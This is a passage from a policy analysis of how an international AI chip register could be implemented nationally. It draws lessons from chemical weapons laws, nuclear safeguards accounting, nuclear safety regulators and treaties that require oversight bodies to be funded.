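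The United Kingdom sets no minimum quantity for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so a company with only a few kilograms would have to report to the national authority even though it would be below the treaty's threshold. The authority would add the company's figures to a national total, and the OPCW would receive only that total. In 2025, 253 organisations contributed to these totals, while nine declared Schedule 2 activities individually and none declared Schedule 3 activities.

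A chip treaty could use the same arrangement. A university with 20 chips would register them with its national regulator, which would give the treaty body only the combined number for small owners. Less commercial information would leave the country, and the regulator could still notice if one buyer was collecting chips from many small owners. The treaty body could not notice this from the combined number, so it would depend on how well the regulator did its job.

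British law also provides some oversight of the authority by requiring ministers to report to Parliament on the Act every year. The 2025 report gives submission dates, inspection counts and the number of licences for Schedule 1 chemicals (11 organisations held one). It does not give the authority's budget or number of staff. Another government could use the report to see that the British system meets its deadlines, but not to judge whether the authority's staff have time to question a suspicious figure.

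### Registration of producers and users in India

India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000 itself includes a chapter on the "Registration of Persons as Producers, Users, etc.", according to the list of contents published by NACWC, India's national authority. Other chapters establish the authority and its powers, provide for inspection, search, seizure and forfeiture, and set out offences and penalties. According to an explanatory text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, a strong system was needed because the government would have to collect data continuously, and to fixed deadlines, from industrial units all over the country.

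The British authority can demand information from anyone who works with the relevant chemicals, but it first has to know whom to ask. In India, a firm that fails to register when it should has broken the law, whatever its chemicals are for, which gives inspectors a separate offence to look for. The register also shows the authority which firms have failed to file this year's figures. The United Kingdom gets some of the same benefit for the most dangerous chemicals by requiring a licence.

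Ownership rules for chips could combine the two approaches by having organisations register once as owners, then report purchases, sales and losses. This would add little burden for honest owners, since most would have to identify themselves to the regulator anyway when they reported their first chip.

The Indian Act also has a schedule of Convention provisions that have the force of law. This avoids the common problem of a statute that paraphrases a treaty and accidentally leaves something out. A chip law with a similar schedule would still have to add the practical details of filing.

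### The American law of 1998

The United States was late in carrying out the Convention, even though it has more capacity to regulate chemicals than almost any other country. It ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty entered into force. Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998, as part of a large spending bill, and the Commerce Department issued the rules on what companies had to declare at the end of December 1999. The first declarations had been due within 30 days of entry into force, so those for American industry were about three years late.

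A gap like this matters more for chips than for chemical plants. A factory will probably be in the same place three years later, but a company can sell or move its chips at any time, and many would be close to obsolete by then. A treaty could require each state to pass its law before ratifying, or at least before it gets any benefit from membership.

#### The president's power to refuse inspections

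The 1998 Act lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security interests. The Convention gives states no such right. They may protect secrets during an inspection, for example by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go, but Article VI obliges them to grant the access that the treaty's annex on verification requires. A refusal could therefore be lawful under American law and still breach the treaty.

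Congress would probably want the same power over inspections of AI data centres, some of which serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If the United States had that power, China would have strong reason to write it into its own law too. Negotiators would do better to include a narrow procedure for sensitive sites in the treaty than to let each parliament write its own exception afterwards.

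#### *Bond v. United States*

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2014, in a case unrelated to warfare. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The charge had some basis in the text, since the Act, like the Convention, defines a chemical weapon to include almost any toxic chemical that someone holds or uses for a non-peaceful purpose.

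All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not made clear enough that it meant the Act to cover a local assault, which American states normally prosecute. They noted that the Convention leaves each country to implement it through its own constitutional processes. The other three thought the Act did cover what Bond had done, but that Congress had no power to make it do so.

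*Bond* did little harm to the Convention, because Pennsylvania could still punish assault. But it shows that a national court may read a treaty-based law more narrowly than the treaty's wording suggests. Chip rules would be easier to defend in court than the charge against Bond, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without relying on a treaty, and the sale and rental of AI chips is plainly interstate commerce. There could still be disputes over marginal cases, such as whether a federal register covers computers that belong to a state government or university. After *Bond*, Congress would be wise to name such owners in the statute.

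### The compliance record since 2003

By February 2003, almost six years after the Convention entered into force, 82 parties had told the OPCW what measures they had taken, but only 42 had laws covering all the key areas. Sims called this "unacceptable" and said it endangered the Convention. That October, the parties agreed an action plan with a target of having national laws in place by November 2005.

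The table shows what followed. The October 2003 figures come from *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), a weaker source than the OPCW's own reports. The 2021 and 2024 figures come from OPCW (2021) and OPCW (2024), and the 2013 and 2025 figures come from the OPCW's 2025 overview.

| Date | Parties that had reported measures or legislation | Parties with laws covering all required areas |
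|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | 82 (55%) | 42 (28%) |
| October 2003 | About 60% | About a third |
| 2013 | 142 (75%) | 107 (57%) |
| 2021 | 158 (82%) | 118 (61%) |
| July 2024 | 164 (85%) | 128 (66%) |
| July 2025 | 166 (86%) | 130 (67%) |

The early and late figures are not strictly comparable, because the parties replaced the criteria in 2013. Since then the OPCW has counted the states that have adopted all the "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable factories. These measures include definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on the scheduled chemicals, criminal law that covers nationals abroad and a national authority. Between 2013 and 2025 the number of states with all of them rose by 23, or about two a year. At that rate, the other 63 would take more than 30 years to adopt them all.

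States have complied much better with the duty to name a national authority, which a government can do by letter, than with the duty to pass laws, which requires parliament. By July 2025, 192 of the 193 parties had named an authority, all but Somalia. More states have also enacted criminal bans than administrative rules. The OPCW counted 153 states that had fully enacted the Convention's main prohibitions, but only about 135 with full reporting rules for trade in the scheduled chemicals. The lower number is more relevant to a chip register, which would consist mostly of reporting rules.

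The countries that matter most for AI chips did well at passing laws. The United States and China have laws covering all the initial measures, as do Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026. Most of the countries that lack some of these laws have few AI chips. If a chip treaty had a similar record, the immediate damage would therefore be limited, but a company that wanted to hide a data centre could choose from dozens of countries with incomplete laws.

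#### The limits of self-reporting

The figures rely on governments' own reports. In 2025 the OPCW asked every party for an update, and 136 replied. For the rest, it generally kept the previous year's classification. Only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation answered, so information is scarcest for the states where the OPCW needs it most. Some of the 27 may have laws they have not reported.

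Some governments reported less complete legislation than they had the year before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. Several told it that they had no full overview of their own laws on the subject. The number of states with rules for initial declarations appears to have fallen from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025, but the earlier figure probably counted something else, such as declarations that states had sent. Only 142 states had reported any legislation in 2013.

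The OPCW queries contradictions in states' answers and reviews their legal texts, which 159 states have submitted in part or in full. But the figures measure only what is in the statute book. They do not show whether a national authority has inspectors, whether it checks companies' figures or whether anyone has ever paid a fine, so a country could be among the 130 without enforcing its law.

### Why the laws are missing, and what assistance achieved

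Lack of capacity explains part of the pattern. Of the 52 African parties, 27 lack complete initial measures, compared with three of the 29 parties in the Western European and Other States group. But poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because Burundi, Burkina Faso and the Central African Republic have complete laws, while Iceland and Kuwait have only partial ones and the Bahamas has reported none.

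Of the 27 states without reported legislation, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, so drafting is not the main obstacle either. Some drafts have been stuck for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia gave up on theirs and planned to start again. The reasons the OPCW lists for delay include more urgent business, elections that bring in ministers who have never heard of the Convention, disagreement between ministries and high staff turnover. It says only a few countries report a lack of technical expertise.

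Low priority therefore seems the best explanation for most of the missing laws. A country with no chemical industry gains little from giving the subject parliamentary time. Open refusals are hard to find in the record, but unwillingness would also be hard to detect, because a government that does not want to legislate may leave the OPCW's letter unanswered, just as an overworked official may. The American delay shows that a state can be years late even when it has the capacity to legislate and a large chemical industry.

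The OPCW gives states a lot of help with passing these laws. In the year to July 2025 it reviewed legal texts from six states, held two forums at which governments looked for gaps in their laws, and brought together African states that lacked complete legislation. It also arranged discussions on five partnerships between national authorities. It ran a programme for four senior decision makers from one country, to persuade them that the law mattered and advise them on getting a bill adopted. If most draft laws are stalled because ministers aren't interested in them, this last programme addresses the problem best.

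Only two more states, the Philippines and Samoa, moved into the complete category that year. The OPCW says its work in the Pacific contributed to Samoa's update, but nobody knows how many states would have legislated without help. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, call tailored and sustained assistance one of the most effective ways to speed up progress. They work for organisations that provide such assistance, so they know it first-hand but also stand to benefit from more of it.

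Legal advice does little to change a government's priorities. The Convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gives a government a reason to join. Those restrictions do not apply to a state that has joined but passed no law, so it has much less reason to pass one. Belfield's plan would make continued access to chips depend on domestic rules, which would keep pressure on states after they join.

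## State accounting for nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to name a national authority but gives little detail on how that authority should check what companies tell it. Nuclear safeguards, the reports and inspections meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, require each state to keep accounts of its nuclear material under rules that list what the accounting system must include. Safeguards are probably the closest working model for a chip register, although they are much more effective against a dishonest company than against a dishonest government.

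### From Article III to a national system

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on the material in all their peaceful nuclear activities. It leaves the details to a separate agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That agreement should enter into force within 18 months of the start of negotiations. The template for these agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153.

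Under paragraph 7 of the template, the state "shall establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of" its nuclear material. A court would probably treat this as an obligation of result. The state may assign this task to any body it chooses.

When a company keeps chips abroad, two states might register them, or neither might. Nuclear accounting rules address the same problem for material that crosses a border. The two states must agree on the point at which responsibility passes, which can be no later than the material's arrival, so one state is always responsible for it. A chip treaty could apply this rule by having the state where the chips are located keep the main account and send a copy to the owner's home state.

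Under the template agreement, the state and the IAEA normally each pay their own costs, so a government can't charge the IAEA for the staff who account for its nuclear material. But the agreement sets no minimum for spending on this work, unlike the treaties that require states to fund their nuclear safety regulators.

Putting the detailed duties in separate agreements has let some states delay accepting them for decades. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) lists four parties to the treaty that still had no agreement in force at the end of 2023: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and Timor-Leste. By mid-2026 only Equatorial Guinea still had none. A chip treaty would avoid this delay if its reporting duties were in the main text.

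Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards. Each has instead voluntarily offered a list of facilities, from which the IAEA chooses where to apply them. In 2023 it applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five countries. The five include the United States and China, which matter most for AI chips, so the nuclear record gives little evidence of whether either would declare a full inventory to an international body.

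### Records, counts and reports

A national system divides nuclear sites into "material balance areas", where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can take a physical inventory by measuring or counting what is present. For each area, the system needs a way to measure material, an estimate of the measurement error, and a procedure for cases where the sender's figure differs from the receiver's. It also needs rules for taking the inventory and checks that people are following the accounting procedures.

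The state must make sure that operators keep accounting and operating records. The accounting records list each batch of material and every change, so that an inspector can work out how much should be in the area on any date. Operating records, such as instrument calibrations, help to explain the figures. Operators must keep both for at least five years.

The state then sends reports to the IAEA. The table gives the deadlines in the template, with the nearest equivalent for chips.

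| Report | Deadline for nuclear material | Chip equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force | First chip declaration |
| Inventory change report | 30 days after the end of the month of the change | Purchases, sales and losses |
| Material balance report | 30 days after a physical inventory | Result of a chip count |
| Special report | Without delay | Suspected theft or a large unexplained loss |
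| Notice of a larger export | Normally two weeks before preparation for shipping | Planned export of many chips |

If a state's inventory of nuclear material changed on 3 March, the report would have to reach the IAEA by 30 April. That is slow compared with the seven days Jones would allow for reporting a chip sale. It could also be too slow to catch a case like the shell company in Malaysia, which sent its H100s to China within weeks. Monthly reports to an international body might still be enough if the national regulator received the details sooner.

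The export notice period is two weeks, as in the MIRI draft, but the notice covers only transfers abroad and needs no approval. The IAEA may inspect or seal the material but may not delay the shipment.

### How the IAEA checks the accounts

In practice, the national authority keeps the accounts of nuclear material and the IAEA audits them. IAEA inspectors first compare the state's reports with the operators' records. They then make their own measurements, take duplicate samples for analysis, check that instruments work, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Under the template, they must make full use of the national system and avoid repeating its work, but the IAEA must base its verification partly on independent measurements.

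The template limits how much inspection a state has to accept. For a reactor, the maximum is 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, it is

30 × √*E* inspector-days,

where *E* is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in kilograms adjusted for enrichment. The maximum for such a plant is never below 450 days. A plant with 900 of these adjusted kilograms could receive up to 900 inspector-days, and one with four times as much material only 1,800. These ceilings protect operators from disruption. A chip treaty would also need a minimum, or the parties could let inspections dwindle to almost nothing.

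Below the ceiling on inspections, the quality of the national system affects how often inspectors come. The IAEA must consider whether the system is independent of the plant operators, whether its reports arrive promptly and match the agency's own findings, and how much material is unaccounted for. A state with a good regulator can therefore expect fewer IAEA inspections. The same rule for chips would give companies such as Microsoft or Amazon a reason to want a competent, well-funded regulator at home, provided that inspections were frequent enough to burden them.

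### The balance equation, for plutonium and for chips

The central calculation compares what the books say should be present with what inspectors find:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing count.

The part in brackets is the book inventory. Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 50,000 chips. It receives 12,000, ships 3,000 to other owners and destroys 500. The book inventory is

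50,000 + 12,000 − 3,000 − 500 = 58,500.

If the book inventory is 58,500 chips and officials count 58,420 at the end of the year, 80 are unaccounted for. Those 80 are only 0.14% of the inventory, but they would fill ten standard eight-chip servers and, at $40,000 each, cost $3.2 million. Staff may have thrown away faulty chips without reporting them or forgotten to record a sale, or someone may have stolen the chips.

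A plutonium processing plant's records can differ from its measured stock even when nobody has taken anything. Much of the material is liquid or powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has an error. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms a year and the error in its balance is 1%, the books could show a false loss of 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips can be counted exactly, so the regulator can expect no gap and demand an explanation for each missing chip.

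Checking identifiers makes the count more useful still. A gap of 80 could also arise if 200 registered chips were missing and 120 unregistered ones were in the building. Officials who checked identifiers would notice both problems. They would also notice if someone had replaced 1,000 new chips with 1,000 old ones, which leaves the total unchanged. States avoid a similar mistake with nuclear material by accounting for uranium, plutonium and thorium separately, so a chip account should have a separate line for each model.

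The equation does not show whether the entries are true. If the company sold 1,000 chips to a smuggler and reported them as destroyed, its books would still balance. Nuclear accounts reduce this risk by naming the sending and receiving areas, so that one operator's shipment should match another's receipt. Jones's rule that buyers confirm each sale would provide the same check on the 3,000 chips shipped. The 500 destroyed chips have no buyer, so the regulator would need proof of destruction, as under the MIRI draft.

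Resale makes chips harder to account for than nuclear material. States track nuclear material as it moves from place to place, and most of it sits in a limited number of licensed sites. Chips can change owners without moving, so officials would have to keep separate records by owner and by location, and reconcile them.

Rental makes accounting harder still, because counting chips does not show who is using them. Short product lives also mean a lot of bookkeeping. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, but a company that replaced its chips every five years would remove about a fifth of its stock each year, or 11,700 of the 58,500. Many of those chips would go to smaller second-hand buyers, who are harder to supervise.

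### Baker's scheme for chip accounts

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts nuclear methods to show how inspectors might verify declared accounts of AI chips. Inspectors would have three main tasks: detecting attempts to send chips to undeclared locations, finding undeclared locations that already house them, and detecting tampering with chips at declared locations. The third task matters because Baker, like Shavit, wants to use mechanisms built into the chips to check how developers train their models. A register of chip owners could omit most of the third task.

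Nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies watch trade in nuclear equipment to catch goods on the way to secret sites. The United States and the Soviet Union went further at a few missile factories, where each stationed about 30 monitors to check every outgoing shipment large enough to hold a banned missile. Monitors at a chip plant would have a harder job because a person can carry out a chip in a bag, so they would have to compare the number of chips produced with the number shipped.

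Nuclear verifiers rely on satellite images, whistleblowers and tips from intelligence agencies to find secret sites. Some agreements let inspectors visit almost any location at short notice. At declared sites, the IAEA uses serial numbers to track bundles of fuel rods, which are easier to count than powder. It also uses seals that show tampering and cameras that record what happens between visits. Most of these methods would suit chips fairly well, although an owner could not seal a server that technicians need to open every week.

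Baker thinks such a scheme could provide at least three layers of defence. By a rough calculation, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less if the rules covered only AI development that uses large amounts of computing power in data centres. This is encouraging for a register, which needs less inspection than training rules do. But the estimate depends on researchers developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing users' data. Extending the rules to clusters of 20 or 50 chips would also raise the cost.

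The paper recommends starting with a limited system that inspectors have the authority to expand. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities. For chips, a treaty might begin with the largest data centres but include the power to inspect smaller ones later without another negotiation.

### What the IAEA says about weak national authorities

The IAEA reported that in 2023, more than 50 years after INFCIRC/153, some states still had no national accounting system. Some authorities also lack legal powers, independence from the operators they supervise, money or technical skill. According to the IAEA, such weaknesses cause problems in supplying information, giving inspectors access, keeping technically sound accounts, and helping with the practical side of inspections. The IAEA spends extra money and effort dealing with these problems, and its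 budget has not kept pace with its work.

The public statement does not name the weak authorities or give the number of their late reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country's accounts were a week late or missing altogether. The OPCW publishes the names of states without complete laws, which at least lets other governments and journalists ask questions. A chip treaty should probably go further and require publication of when each state's declaration was due and when it arrived, which would reveal nothing about where the chips are.

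The IAEA held more than 20 training events in the year to June 2025 and taught at least 358 experts from 147 states, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). That is an average of between two and three people per state, which could make a real difference to an authority with two employees but not to a large one. The IAEA has also built a secure online portal for reports, which 127 states had joined.

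The COMPASS programme gives a few countries more intensive help. Seven took part in a two-year pilot that ended in 2023 and included 96 activities, about 14 per country. A second round began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. In the year to June 2025, this round included two reviews of national regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection. Eighteen partners, mostly governments, support COMPASS.

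These figures measure effort, and the IAEA does not report how many of the countries now file better accounts. Practice inspections and a review of the rules seem better suited to a chip regulator than general training, because they would show whether its staff can do a count and act on what they find. But at four countries a round, such help would take decades to reach every weak authority.

### Options for states with few chips

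A country with 200 AI chips does not need a regulator designed for a country with two million. Nuclear safeguards reduce the burden on states with little material in several ways, one of which went badly wrong.

The simplest is an exemption with a national limit. At a state's request, the IAEA exempts small amounts of material, but the total exempted in that state may never exceed set quantities, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. A chip treaty could let a government exempt its small owners up to a total of, say, 1,000 chips. The government would need at least a rough count of exempt chips to know when it had reached the limit. Jones's exemption for low-risk owners has no national limit.

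The second way is a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the detailed procedures for a state with little or no nuclear activity. The original version, from 1974, suspended even the duty to file an initial inventory report and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the IAEA had to accept a state's assurance that it had almost nothing. In 2005 the IAEA's board restored the initial report and some inspections, and made the protocol unavailable to any state with an existing or planned nuclear facility.

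However, the IAEA could not impose the new text, because each state had to agree to the change. Twenty years later, in June 2025, 86 states had the revised version and 13 still had the original. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether nuclear material in states with the original remains in peaceful use. The IAEA reports that for 2024 it reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and that the other 15 all had the original protocol.

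A state can outgrow such an arrangement, as Saudi Arabia did. It still had the original protocol at the end of 2023, when an Argentine company had almost finished building a research reactor there, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). It gave up the protocol within about a year. A country could acquire chips much faster than it could build a reactor, since one large data centre might increase its stock a hundredfold within months. Reduced duties in a chip treaty should therefore end automatically once a state passes a threshold, and even states with the fewest chips should file a first declaration and admit inspectors.

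#### Shared accounting bodies

States can also account for nuclear material jointly, as European Union members do through Euratom, a nuclear community created in 1957. Operators report to the European Commission, which sends its own inspectors and passes the accounts to the IAEA. The Commission is also one of very few international bodies that can punish private companies directly. Under the Euratom Treaty, its sanctions range from a warning to taking away a company's nuclear material.

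Argentina and Brazil use a lighter arrangement. In 1991, after years of nuclear rivalry, they set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. Each country keeps its own national authority, and the IAEA also carries out inspections.

Ten countries with 200 chips each could follow either example and pay for one office with a few trained inspectors, instead of ten offices with hardly any staff. The ABACC version would be easier to set up, because few regions have an institution like the Commission that can bind companies directly. Inspectors from a neighbouring country may also be less willing than local officials to overlook an important investor's missing chips. But both examples involve states with substantial nuclear industries and capable national agencies, so they offer less evidence that merging several weak regulators would produce a good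 one.

### When the state itself is cheating

National accounts help a government catch a company that hides material, but a government that is hiding material itself can falsify them. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme despite having a safeguards agreement, and inspectors uncovered it in 1991, after the Gulf War. The IAEA had concentrated on the sites that Iraq declared. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors on routine visits could normally go only to agreed points within such sites.

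The discovery in Iraq, followed by trouble with North Korea, led the IAEA to adopt the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some the state has not declared. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 states. The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has both agreements. It reached this conclusion for 75 states for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating 63 others.

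Baker found several major failures to detect violations under the older agreements, but no known ones under this stronger system. Violations that nobody detected would be missing from the record, but the comparison still suggests that access to undeclared sites made a large difference. A chip treaty with a register but no such access would resemble the system that failed in Iraq.

Iran's safeguards agreement contains the same national accounting duty as everyone else's, but Iran stopped reporting in 2025, after inspectors had already found evidence of undeclared activity. In May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that Iran had not credibly explained nuclear material at three undeclared locations, which the IAEA linked to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iranian nuclear sites were attacked that June, and IAEA (2025)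 recorded that by 3 September Iran had sent no accounts for any facility since the attacks. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material at several facilities. Its board insisted in 2026 that Iran could not suspend the agreement on its own, but this did not give inspectors the missing information about the material's location.

Declarations are useful even when a state lies, because the state has to invent details that others can check. Baker cites Syria, where the IAEA thinks a building destroyed in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A government that hid 10,000 chips would have to make its declaration agree with import records, electricity use and the accounts of companies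 abroad.

Hidden AI chips would be harder to detect after their removal than nuclear material. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, sometimes many years after the work has ended. Even 10,000 chips would leave no comparable trace in a room, so inspectors would have to arrive while the chips were still there or prove the case from documents and witnesses.

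## Treaties that require national bodies to be funded

Nuclear safeguards require a state to keep accounts of its nuclear material but let it decide how much to spend on the work. A few other treaties contain a resourcing clause, which requires a state to give a national body enough money, staff or expertise. The clause for nuclear power stations has been in force longest and has been tested most severely. Europe has since put similar wording into a treaty and a law on AI.

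### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), in force since 1996, applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. Under Article 7, each party must license its plants, inspect them and enforce the rules, if necessary by revoking a licence. Article 8 requires the party to give this work to a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources to fulfil its assigned responsibilities". The United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI chips, have both joined the convention and so have already accepted such a clause.

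The wording ties adequacy to the regulator's tasks, so a country with one reactor can have a smaller regulator than a country with fifty. A regulator can also fail the test even if it has enough money. A chip regulator with a large budget would lack adequate authority if it had no legal power to enter the cloud company's second building, and it would lack competence if none of its staff could tell one model of chip from another.

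Article 11 also requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure that every installation has enough money and qualified staff for its safety. A chip treaty could similarly make large owners employ someone to keep their inventories, which would leave the regulator with fewer errors to sort out.

#### Separation from promotion

Article 8 also requires "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. An official whose ministry wants more power stations may hesitate to close one. Chip regulators face the same conflict. The Malaysian ministry that issues chip export permits must also attract investment, and BIS belongs to a department that promotes American business.

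The clause separates functions but does not require the regulator to be outside the ministry. A government could claim to comply by putting the two jobs in different offices of the same building. The wording on separation is also weaker. A party "shall establish or designate" a regulator, which looks like an obligation of result, but need only take "appropriate steps to ensure" the separation, which looks like an obligation of conduct.

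#### The peer review

The parties examine each other's compliance at review meetings, which the Convention requires at least every three years. Before each meeting, every party submits a report on what it has done to meet its obligations, including those in Article 8. The other parties may discuss the report and ask for clarification, often in smaller groups. The parties then publish a summary of the issues discussed and the conclusions reached.

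This review puts only mild pressure on states because the debates are confidential and the parties must adopt the public summary by consensus, which lets a state block a sentence that calls its regulator weak. If two parties disagree about whether a regulator has enough staff, Article 29 requires only that they consult at a meeting. The Convention has no inspectors, court or penalty, and its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention".

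### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan belonged to the Convention from the start. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The other parties could have questioned this arrangement at four review meetings before 2011. The debates are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how hard any party pressed Japan to change it, but NISA remained part of the ministry.

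A more thorough review in 2007 also failed to change this. The IAEA sent foreign regulators to examine NISA, under a separate service that states may request. They judged that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy promotion agency, and suggested only that the law could make that independence clearer.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far more than the plant could withstand. It did not give that figure to the nuclear regulator, NISA, until four days before the accident. A commission that Japan's parliament set up concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that the regulators had come to serve the industry they supervised, partly because they lacked the expertise to challenge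 it.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, led by five commissioners and attached to the environment ministry. The law restricted transfers of its staff back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the new authority absorbed a technical support organisation, which roughly doubled its staff to about 1,000. An IAEA team visited in 2016 and praised the authority's independence, but said its inspectors needed better training and more freedom to decide what to inspect. Parliament changed the inspection law in 2017, and a new inspection system began in 2020.

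Article 8 was the same before and after the accident, so it cannot explain the change. Peer review also failed to expose the weakness in time. The 2016 visit went better because it made specific recommendations to a government that by then wanted a strong regulator. One country is limited evidence, and reviews may have quietly improved regulators elsewhere. Still, the Japanese case suggests that a resourcing clause and a polite review are too weak to correct a regulator whose government is content with it.

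Chip regulators might be harder to correct than nuclear regulators. Nuclear meltdowns were impossible to hide and made reform politically urgent, but 10,000 missing chips could go unnoticed for years. A chip treaty would therefore need reviewers who look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong and can publish their findings without the state's consent.

### Budgets for torture prevention

The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) has a shorter clause on resources, and an international body regularly comments on how states apply it. Each party must have at least one independent national body that visits prisons, police cells and other places of detention. States must let these bodies choose where to go and whom to interview. Under Article 18, states "undertake to make available the necessary resources" for the work. A United Nations guide explains that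 the drafters made providing resources an explicit legal duty because a national body is of little use if it cannot function.

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, made up of 25 independent experts, visits countries and advises both governments and the national bodies. Many governments have given the national bodies' visiting work to an existing ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against the state. This saves money, but the visits then compete with the ombudsman's other work. In one report, the Subcommittee asked for a separate line in the national budget, large enough for the national body to carry out its visits, hire outside experts, and recruit and train more staff. In a report on Turkey, it also recommended that the national body have its own premises. Elsewhere, it advised the national body to make its own budget request to the legislature.

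A chip register is likely to face the same problem, since Jones suggested that its regulator could be part of a wider AI regulator. If a minister asked that regulator to deal with deepfakes before an election, it might reassign the chip inspectors, and a combined budget would hide this. A separate budget line would let other governments see the transfer, but would not prevent it.

IDPC's *Mexico* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the Subcommittee credited Mexico with giving its national body a solid legal framework and adequate resources, though the Subcommittee was worried about the gap between Mexico's laws and their application. Poland's human rights commissioner, who also runs the country's torture prevention visits, has complained of too little money to carry out the full mandate. GANHRI (2017), the worldwide association of national human rights institutions, noted the complaint when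 it reviewed the commissioner's accreditation. The Czech Public Defender of Rights reports that the Subcommittee's annual report for 2024 again stressed states' duty to fund these bodies. The repeated reminders suggest that shortages are common, but the Subcommittee's remarks do not show how many states underfund their national bodies.

Under Article 16 of the Protocol, the Subcommittee sends its recommendations to the state in confidence, and its report normally stays confidential unless the state asks for publication. If a state refuses to cooperate or act on the recommendations, the UN's Committee against Torture may publish the report or make a public statement. This is the Protocol's strongest sanction, and it goes further than the nuclear convention because a majority of the Committee can impose it without the state's agreement.

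Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* reports that the Subcommittee made only four visits in 2025, half as many as planned, because the UN was short of cash. At four visits a year, the Subcommittee would visit each of the 96 parties once every 24 years. A chip treaty that relied on outside reviewers to judge national budgets would also need a secure budget for the reviewers.

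### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The first binding international treaty on AI also requires parties to resource their oversight bodies. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 26, each party must establish or designate at least one "effective mechanism" to oversee compliance. It must ensure that these bodies act independently and impartially and have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources".

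This is nearly the same as Article 8 of the nuclear convention, but it has no specific rule on separating oversight from promotion. The reporting duty is weaker. Each party must report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and companies. The treaty does not require the report to cover the oversight bodies' budgets or staff, and it leaves the report's format to the parties.

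#### Companies

The full obligations apply to public authorities and to private organisations acting for them. For other companies, a state need only "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice when it signs or ratifies, but may change it at any time.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway and the EU chose to apply the obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them. An oversight body has much less to enforce under the second option, however well funded it is, because it oversees the obligations as the state has implemented them.

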